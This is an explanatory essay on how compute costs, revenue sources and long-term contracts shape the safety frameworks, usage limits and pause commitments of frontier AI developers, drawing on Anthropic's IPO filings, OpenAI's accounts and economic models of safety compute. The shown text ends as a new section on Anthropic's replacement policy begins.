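# How commercial pressures and cost structures shape the safety and access policies of frontier AI developers

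## What frontier AI developers sell and spend, and how the question can be tested

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and several Chinese companies compete with them. Each developer decides how much testing a model needs before release, who may use it, and what would lead the company to withhold it. Most of the American developers have published some of these policies in a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks.

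Frontier AI developers have different sources of revenue, owners and promises, but several of their policies have grown alike. For example, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. All of them need enormous amounts of computing power, and its cost could explain this convergence. Several other factors could also explain it, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the business works.

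### What a frontier model costs

A developer pays mainly for pretraining, research, inference and staff. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, runs a model over very large amounts of data. Research covers the experiments, failed runs and smaller trial models that surround pretraining. Inference is running a finished model to answer users, and every request uses compute (the capacity of chips, data centres and power). Staff account for much of the remaining spending.

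Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, found that final training runs made up a small share of what OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent on research compute. Their share of the actual computation may be higher than their share of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

A separate Epoch AI breakdown put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for research and training compute, $2.7 billion for inference, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Research compute made up about 42 per cent of spending at Anthropic, 45 per cent at MiniMax and 59 per cent at Z.ai, which spent very little on inference. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's own projections. They are probably too low, since CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives an operating loss of $8.06 billion for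 that year, taken from the company's IPO prospectus. Epoch AI estimates that research and inference each used roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

The timing of these costs is also a risk, because data centres take a year or two to build and a developer has to reserve capacity based on a guess about what customers will pay when it opens. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this risk on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and stood near $10 billion, so the same growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If the company bought compute for that outcome and then earned $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

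Amodei also offered a simplified model of the industry, with made-up numbers. A developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it for inference, which brings in $150 billion of revenue. Ignoring staff costs, the developer makes $50 billion. If customers want only half as much inference, revenue falls to $75 billion, the developer loses $25 billion, and $75 billion of compute is left for research. If they instead want 50% more, revenue rises to $225 billion and only $25 billion of compute is left for research. The compute bill is the same in each case because, as Amodei put it, "you decide the amount of compute first", and demand then determines how much of it goes to research.

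Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that compute requires "commitments made years in advance". OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. She believes that more compute would have brought in more customers. Compute and revenue did grow at similar rates, but this could also have happened because revenue paid for the compute, so the figures don't show how much a developer loses by buying less.

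Long contracts make it hard for developers to cut their costs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders supplied nearly all of the money as debt, much of it before the company's revenue jumped in 2026. For the chips, Anthropic promised five years of lease payments, and the supplier Broadcom agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders without Broadcom's protection were also last in line for repayment. They asked for 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the protected debt, and evidently saw some chance that the payments would stop.

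The cost of a safety measure depends on where it falls in this budget. A misuse classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers for dangerous content, adds a little to the cost of every request. If a developer delays pretraining, it loses time against rivals, though it can use the chips to serve customers or run experiments in the meantime. Holding back a finished model is probably the most expensive choice, because the developer has already paid to train it and gives up revenue it was counting on to pay for compute it has contracted for.

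### Ways of earning it back

Businesses that build AI into their own work usually pay by volume, counted in tokens, the small units of text or code that a model reads and writes. In its prospectus, Anthropic expects revenue from this usage to remain "the substantial majority of total revenue", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and its five largest customers supply about a quarter of the total. Amodei considers business customers less fickle than consumers, but losing one very large customer would still hurt the company.

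Subscriptions bring in a fixed monthly sum from individuals and teams. OpenAI's early growth came from them, and it now earns about as much from businesses as from consumers, Friar said in an interview summarised in The AI Corner's *OpenAI's $122B masterclass*. Most people who use a chatbot pay nothing. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* (张, 2026) reports that about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users paid in 2025, and that answering the rest cost OpenAI $3.9 billion a year. Advertising can earn money from those users, and OpenAI has added it to the free version. Google and Meta had built very large advertising businesses long before they trained chatbots.

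Government work can pay well, but much of it has to be tailored to the customer. Z.ai earned 73.7 per cent of its 2025 revenue by installing models on the premises of customers such as government bodies, state-owned companies and banks. Because each installation had to be delivered and maintained separately, the company moved away from this work, and its share of revenue fell to 13.5 per cent in the first half of 2026.

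Cloud companies can also sell models along with the computing power they rent out. Google and Alibaba do this with their own models. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell compute to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with the company, and Amazon and Google also own part of it.

Some developers publish a model's parameters, known as open weights, so that anyone can run and modify the model. This spreads the model quickly but makes it hard to charge for. When Z.ai released the weights of its GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, twelve other companies were selling access to it within a day. Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, dropped from 88 to 22 per cent in twenty days. DeepSeek is thought to receive only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on DeepSeek models.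 Open weights therefore make most commercial sense for a company with something else to sell, such as cloud computing, or with owners willing to wait for returns. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) reports that Moonshot and Alibaba now want a share of the revenue that large users make from their open models.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

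### Nine developers compared

The table shows the main differences as of late 2026. The grades and safety framework entries are as of mid-2026.

| Developer | Main revenue | Control | Safety framework | Usual access | Index grade (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and business use; some advertising | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | Yes | Closed models, free and paid | C (2.28) |
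| Anthropic | Business use paid by volume | Public benefit corporation; founders and a trust | Yes | Closed models, free and paid | C+ (2.66) |
| Google DeepMind | Google's advertising and cloud | Unit of listed Alphabet | Yes | Closed models; smaller open ones | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Advertising | Listed; Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes | Yes | Closed models; open weights earlier | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Subscriptions; advertising on X | Part of SpaceX, under Elon Musk | Yes | Closed models; some older open ones | F (0.65) |
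| Mistral | Business and government contracts | Private; founders and investors | No full one | Open weights and paid access | F (0.33) |
| DeepSeek | Cheap paid use | Private; founder Liang Wenfeng | No | Open weights and paid access | F (0.47) |
| Moonshot | Subscriptions and paid use | Private; founders and investors | Not assessed | Open weights and paid access | Not graded |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud | Listed company | No | Open weights; best models paid | D- (0.87) |

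A public benefit corporation is a US for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

The grades come from the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, rated nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing. Z.ai, which the table leaves out, received a D-. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine returned. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best from A to F against fixed standards, choosing how to weigh the indicators within each area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the area grades.

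The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this method relies on what companies choose to publish and cannot check their claims. It often cannot distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about them, so a low grade partly reflects a lack of disclosure. The choice of indicators also biases the grades, because companies get credit for returning the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. The grades are better suited to separating the highest-scoring companies from the lowest than to ranking companies with similar scores.

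Even so, the scores do not line up with any one column. Google and Meta both earn most of their revenue from advertising, but Google's unit scores clearly higher. Anthropic and OpenAI sell somewhat different things but have similar scores. Mistral has the lowest score, although it is based in the European Union, which has gone further than most in regulating AI. Nine companies are too few for statistics, so particular decisions and what they cost are better evidence.

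### Ordinary profit seekers, or competitors in safety

Some critics treat a frontier developer as an ordinary profit-seeking company, whatever its founders say about their mission. They argue that only technology giants and large investors can fund the compute needed to stay at the frontier, and that those backers expect a return. A developer that gave up too much revenue for safety would lose the money to a less careful rival. On this view, unusual ownership structures last only while they do not interfere with profit, and a company's own safety rules bind it only until its management rewrites them. The critics often cite November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's money and compute, offered to hire him and his colleagues, and Altman returned as chief executive within days.

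People who argue this way expect companies to resist outside rules and internal promises that would cost them money. They don't expect companies to neglect safety altogether, because research that makes a model more predictable also makes it a better product. A more hopeful version of the argument is that lawsuits, fines and nervous customers can make unsafe products expensive, much as costly break-ins created a market for computer security, and that the profit motive will then lead companies to make safer products.

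The argument is strong on the pressure backers can apply but weaker on how evenly that pressure falls. Anthropic's seven founders expect to control 50.1 per cent of the votes on key matters after the company's listing, according to CNA, so ordinary shareholders will have little power to overrule them. Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract in 2026 rather than allow unrestricted military use of its models. A sceptic can answer that a reputation for principle is also worth money. That may be true, but if every sacrifice is treated as marketing, no evidence could count against the theory.

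Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic aims to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". This strategy is called a race to the top. If customers, recruits and legislators favour the more careful company, its rivals have to copy its precautions or lose ground. The plan works only while Anthropic is successful enough for others to care what it does. This is a drawback, because it gives a mission-led company the same reason to chase revenue and capability as an ordinary company.

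Amodei is less confident about competition in the essay than its slogan suggests. He warns that commercial incentives can also drive a race to the bottom, and he now wants developers to improve their models more slowly. He proposes three steps, but in the essay Anthropic committed to only one, giving outside evaluators access much like that of employees. Common limits on speed would need governments and other companies to join. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noticed a change of tone in the prospectus, which he thinks plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic expects investors to dislike such costs, which is roughly what the sceptics would predict.

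Both camps can accept that developers have become more alike, but they disagree about the direction of the change. A race to the top should spread precautions that cost money, while ordinary profit seeking should spread the cheap ones and weaken the rest.

### Five explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation for developers' safety and access policies is that they share the same costs and competitive pressures. If every developer must find demand for compute it has already ordered, and a rival can take its customers within weeks, all of them should relax or tighten their policies at about the same time, whatever they sell or believe. The market has few enough major developers for this to happen. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held almost 90 per cent of the business market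 at the end of 2025, and argues that their models have become hard to tell apart.

On this account, a developer with its own chips and a wealthy parent company should be under less pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had under a quarter of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while Google and Meta had large stocks of their own. But this financial protection is shrinking. The combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026).

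Costs can also lead developers to adopt different policies. Fortune (2026) links Chinese developers' preference for open models to tighter capital, scarcer chips and a smaller home market. The cost explanation therefore predicts similar policies only among companies under similar constraints. If developers with very different budgets made the same change at the same time, that would count against it.

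One explanation is that a developer's policies depend on who pays it. A company that lives on advertising gains from free access and long conversations. One that sells to banks and software firms gains from reliability and a reputation that a cautious buyer can defend to its board. A cloud company can afford to give model weights away. If this explanation is right, developers with the same source of income should have similar policies, and a developer that changes its source of income should change its policies soon afterwards. Alibaba looks like an early example, since Antena 3's *Nici măcar giganţii AI ai Chinei nu-şi dau seama* reports that the company has begun to charge for its best models.

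If stated values and governance matter, mission-led developers should act differently from the rest even when that means losing revenue or time. Good evidence would be a developer that keeps accepting such losses after its rivals decline to follow. A mission statement alone proves little. Legal form is also weak evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which must balance profit and purpose but don't have to put purpose first. It matters more who can overrule management and whether they ever do.

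If law and government pressure drive developers' policies, developers should publish or revise their safety documents shortly before legal deadlines, and companies outside a law's reach should lag behind. California's SB 53, a law on the transparency of frontier developers, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A government can also act directly, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release. Legal pressure is a weaker explanation for changes that no law required, or that came well before one was in sight.

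The last explanation comes from sociology. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar even when the similarity does not make them more efficient. They gave three reasons: governments and powerful suppliers impose common forms, professionals with the same training bring the same habits to each employer, and organisations that don't know what works copy whichever peers seem most successful or legitimate. The second and third reasons fit frontier safety, where specialists move between developers (former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic) and nobody knows what works. If imitation shapes safety policies, developers will borrow the vocabulary and layout of a leader's policy even when no saving or legal duty explains it, and their documents will resemble one another more than their practices do.

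These accounts overlap, and a single shared policy is rarely enough to tell them apart. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for instance, all forbid customers to use their services to develop competing AI models. Brookings attributes the bans to the self-interest of companies with few rivals, but one legal department could just as well have copied standard wording from another. The order of events helps to distinguish these explanations. Imitation also becomes more likely if a developer adopts the policy when it has no commercial reason to do so.

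Anthropic is the hardest company for which to separate the business-model explanation from the values explanation. It emphasizes its safety mission more than other developers do, and it sells mainly to businesses, which have their own reasons to want a careful supplier. If a precaution pleases those customers, both explanations fit equally well. Decisions that alienate paying customers, or put Anthropic at a disadvantage in competing for new ones, are much more informative, as are decisions by companies with no safety mission to protect.

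## Where the money and computing power go: the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic filed its IPO prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. Before the filing, outsiders had to rely on leaked projections to estimate how the company divided its compute between customers and research. The prospectus does not list safety costs separately, but its figures allow a rough estimate of what a given amount of safety work would cost Anthropic and how much that cost depends on where the compute comes from.

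### How Anthropic uses its compute

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the spending and compares it with the year before.

| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
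| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude (at most) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

The figure for the cost of serving customers comes from Anthropic's accounts. Tom's Hardware estimated the last two rows, because Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose the split.

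Serving customers has become very profitable for Anthropic, which kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Marketing and the fees it pays to cloud companies that resell Claude reduced this to 66 cents. Tom's Hardware suggests that serving costs were low partly because Anthropic did not have enough compute to meet all the demand. Anthropic's customers, at least, now more than cover the cost of serving them, whereas in April Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had described a structural margin problem, in which every new customer brings new compute costs. Research is the main reason for Anthropic's operating loss of $693 million in the half-year.

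About 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the true share may be higher. Anthropic also warns that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If that week was typical, safety research used very roughly $0.36 billion of compute in the half-year, or 4 per cent of the total.

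### Too little compute now, and $900 billion of it on order

Anthropic usually books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but it booked too little for 2026. It said in the spring that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of extra compute at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

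Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. In the third it made an operating loss of $567 million, although revenue rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion. A $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme accounts for the loss, and Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion without it. But compute costs also rose faster than revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that they increased by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, over the first nine months of the year. This implies that compute cost about $9.8 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. That was about 58 per cent of revenue, compared with 48 per cent in the second quarter.

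In February, Amodei warned about the risk of buying too much compute, and Anthropic has since taken on much more of that risk. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030. Deals without a fixed price could add $150 billion to $175 billion. About $70 billion falls due within a year, and Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reported $518 billion for the coming year, based on an earlier draft, but that figure probably covers several years.

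The table lists the largest contracts with stated amounts, as Tom's Hardware found them in the October filing.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | No, except on default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
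| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only for a breach or late or poor delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda does not secure its site |

Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so its sales have to keep growing quickly for several years.

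Because most of these payments are fixed, Anthropic saves very little money if it slows its research for safety reasons. It can sell the spare compute while demand is high, but if demand falls, it will be paying for idle chips. It will then be least able to afford a delay and under the most pressure to release something new.

Anthropic has plenty of cash, however. As thezvi points out, it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion of it. It can therefore afford to lose some revenue for a safety measure, and the contracts constrain what it can do in 2028 more than what it can do now.

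### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the accounts show that OpenAI took in $13.07 billion, spent $34 billion and made an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft.

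According to The Korea Times, Anthropic earned nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and spent $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure. It spent about $2.75 for every dollar it earned, compared with about $2.60 for OpenAI. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing, while Anthropic sold mainly to businesses. Even so, Anthropic's losses that year were similar to OpenAI's relative to its size, and it still needed to find more revenue.

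The two companies may be moving in different directions in how they divide their compute. According to estimates collected in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, at least 62 per cent went to uses other than serving paying customers in 2025, and at least 73 per cent in the first half of 2026. The categories do not match exactly, since the Anthropic figures include free users, but the estimates give no sign that shared costs have pushed the two companies towards the same split.

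### What 5 per cent of the compute would cost

Five per cent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 was worth about $0.45 billion. Judging by the week in July, moving that much to safety research would have roughly doubled the compute it received.

If Anthropic had taken all of this compute from paying customers, those customers would have lost almost 19 per cent of the compute that served them. Anthropic earned $6.84 for each dollar of serving costs ($16.29 billion divided by $2.38 billion). At that rate, the transfer would have reduced revenue by about $3.1 billion and increased the half-year's operating loss from $0.7 billion to about $3.8 billion, not counting any savings on reseller fees.

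If Anthropic had taken it from research, it would have lost no sales at first, but later models would have arrived a little later. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this relationship, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The transfer would have cut research compute by about 7.5 per cent, which in this model slows progress by about 3.5 per cent, or six days over half a year. Even a delay that short can matter, because customers compare models closely and can switch to a better one. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but grew by 47 per cent in the third, and thezvi attributes part of the slower growth to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's.

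The $3.1 billion estimate uses average revenue per dollar of serving costs. The actual loss depends on how much Anthropic earns from the particular uses it gives up, and it would presumably give up the least valuable ones first. For example, a subscriber on a fixed monthly fee pays the same for heavy or light use, so Anthropic loses no revenue from a tighter limit unless the subscriber cancels.

Anthropic could also raise its prices if it had less to sell. Gan cites short-run estimates of the price elasticity of demand for tokens that are just above one, so a 1 per cent price rise reduces use by slightly more than 1 per cent. If the elasticity ε is constant, revenue is proportional to Q^(1 − 1/ε), where Q is the quantity sold. With an elasticity of 1.1, selling 19 per cent less would reduce revenue by only about 2 per cent, or $0.3 billion. A single developer's customers would probably react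 more strongly to a price rise, because they can go to a rival. With an elasticity of 3, the loss would be about 13 per cent, or $2.1 billion.

The price of replacement compute also limits the loss. Even if compute at short notice cost three times as much as usual, Anthropic could have replaced the $0.45 billion of compute for about $1.3 billion, but only if a supplier had capacity to sell. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply everything it needs.

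The loss could also be larger than the average suggests if poor service drove away a major customer. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its largest clients have no long-term contract. Overall, though, $3.1 billion is probably too high an estimate of the loss from a transfer the company planned in advance.

### Gan's model of who should pay

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether compute for safety should be taken from customers or from capability research. In his model, a developer initially devotes 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts.

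The pace of research depends on the square root of research compute. Halving the research share therefore slows progress to about 71 per cent of its former pace, and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later risk. The chance of losing control of AI in a given month is

[h(F) + k(F) × pace of progress] × e^(−S)

where F is the level of capability, h is the risk from spending time at that level and k is the risk from each advance beyond it. A regulator chooses the shares that minimise the total risk, with two restrictions. Customers may lose services worth at most 11.5 per cent of what they would have received over the 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

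Taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but the developer also spends longer at each dangerous level. In Gan's main case, the benefit of the extra time is larger than the added risk, and compute taken from research reduces risk by 25 per cent more than the same amount taken from customers.

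However, slower research also harms customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will no longer need once the period ends. The harm depends on how much of the freed compute they could use. Gan's funding threshold is the customer share of compute, after the period ends, at which both sources are equally good value. In the main case it is 63.5 per cent. If customers could use more than that, the resources for the extra safety research should come from them. If they could use less, resources should come from capability research as well.

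A developer that already spends most of its compute on research loses little time by giving up one percentage point of it. Gan finds that if capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute, it is better to take compute from that research than from customers, however much customers could use later. (The 64 per cent figure is close to the funding threshold by coincidence.) At Anthropic, 73 per cent of compute spending did not go to paying customers, so Gan concludes that the compute should come from capability research there.

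The conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the 73 per cent includes free users, safety research and Anthropic's ordinary use of Claude. Gan accepts that the true research share could be below 64 per cent. Without free access, Tom's Hardware's estimate is about 66 per cent. Subtracting the 6 per cent of research compute that went to safety leaves about 62 per cent, which is already below 64 per cent.

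The answer also depends on Gan's assumption that the value of services rises with the square root of their quantity. When he uses an exponent of 0.75 instead of 0.5, the funding threshold falls to 42.9 per cent, and the burden should fall on customers in both of his main scenarios. With an exponent of 0.25, the threshold rises to 239.9 per cent, and the burden should fall on research in both.

The probabilities of catastrophe are inputs to the model, so its results don't measure how dangerous AI is. Gan takes a 75 per cent chance of losing control at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and repeats the calculation with 25 per cent. If customers fund extra safety research and the developer does most of it early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent. The funding threshold is the same in both cases, so a reader who thinks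 75 per cent is far too high can still use that part of the analysis. A more serious limitation is that the model contains only one developer, with no profit motive, and represents its rivals by a fixed deadline.

Gan also concludes that Anthropic must value research more than the revenue it gives up, because it keeps most of its compute for research even though it has more demand than it can serve. This need not have anything to do with safety. A company that expected better models to increase later sales would make the same choice.

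*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a much larger change than 5 per cent. In its example, capability research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. Companies would log all their computing work so that auditors could check the split. Current customers would benefit, which makes the change easier to afford than it first appears, but a company that made it alone would probably fall behind its rivals.

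### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led a new team for this work, called Superalignment.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

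The promise was also smaller than it sounded. OpenAI's compute grew almost tenfold between 2023 and 2025, so if the pledge covered only the compute OpenAI was using in 2023, a fifth of that would have been about 2 per cent of its capacity in 2025. OpenAI published no yearly schedule and gave outsiders no way to check its progress, so it could neglect the pledge without publicly dropping it.

### The falling cost of misuse classifiers

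Anthropic's first published design for misuse classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computing power needed for inference by 23.7 per cent and led the model to refuse an additional 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. In January 2026, Anthropic described a newer design that adds only about 1 per cent to the computing power needed. It screens every exchange with a check of the model's internal activity, which takes little computing power, and uses a larger classifier only on exchanges that the check flags as suspicious.

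Classifiers that added 23.7 per cent to half-year serving costs of $2.38 billion would cost about $560 million, more than the 5 per cent transfer in the example above. Adding 1 per cent would cost about $24 million. Both figures are illustrative, because Anthropic does not run the same classifiers on every model and its reported serving costs may already include the cost of running them. Still, the cost of compute is no longer a good reason for a large developer to go without classifiers. Wrongly refused requests probably cost it more than the compute does, because they annoy legitimate customers.

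Acting on misuse can be much more expensive than detecting it. According to Mint, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI developers that trained models on Claude's answers. On revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. But turning customers away costs less when compute is scarce. Anthropic had other customers waiting for compute, and it could have sold them much of what the rule-breakers were using.

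### Usage limits and price tiers

The same shortage affects customers who have broken no rules. *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026) describes how Anthropic tightened Claude's usage limits in late March 2026 on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time, when demand was highest. Subscribers to Claude Pro, the cheaper paid plan, reached their limits sooner than a year before. This fits the difference between average and marginal revenue, since a subscriber on a fixed fee brings in no extra money by using Claude at a busy time.

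The limits did not solve the problem. Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026) reports that by mid-April, frequent outages were driving some of Anthropic's business clients to competitors. The head of a cloud company told the Wall Street Journal that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. Even GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had to ration access, and in April it stopped accepting new subscribers to its Copilot coding assistant.

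Developers also ration access by price. OpenAI introduced a $200-a-month subscription in December 2024, and Anthropic followed in April 2025 with $100 and $200 plans that allowed much heavier use than its $20 plan. For business customers, OpenAI began charging more per token during 2025 for faster and more reliable service, and Anthropic offered reserved capacity to those who committed to a certain amount in advance. When compute is short, these arrangements protect the customers who pay most, and people with small budgets wait or use weaker models.

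Anthropic relaxed its usage limits after renting the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's xAI had built, with about 220,000 Nvidia processors. According to an unsigned article, *Anthropic’s growth is outrunning its compute*, it doubled the five-hour limits of its coding tool, Claude Code, for paying subscribers and dropped the peak-time restrictions on Pro and the more expensive Max plan. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, offered more use for the same money than Claude Code, and an expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* attributed this simply to OpenAI having more compute. The amount of compute each company had at the time is enough to explain these usage limits, without appealing to either company's values or its attitude to safety.

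## The retreat from promises to pause

A promise to pause is potentially the most expensive safety measure a frontier developer can adopt. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. By then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published frameworks that made their safeguards depend partly on what rivals did.

### Anthropic's promise, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic was the first developer to publish a safety framework, which it calls the Responsible Scaling Policy. The early versions consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model gained a certain dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone with basic training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was a strict set of protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels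 largely undefined, and planned to define them as its models came closer to needing them.

Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would have to pause.

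Anthropic's original 2023 promise to pause had an exception, but only for an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to let it lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that put the world at serious risk. If Anthropic did this, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

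In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it was not certain that the model needed them. The safeguards were ready, so the company did not have to pause.

### What replaced the promise

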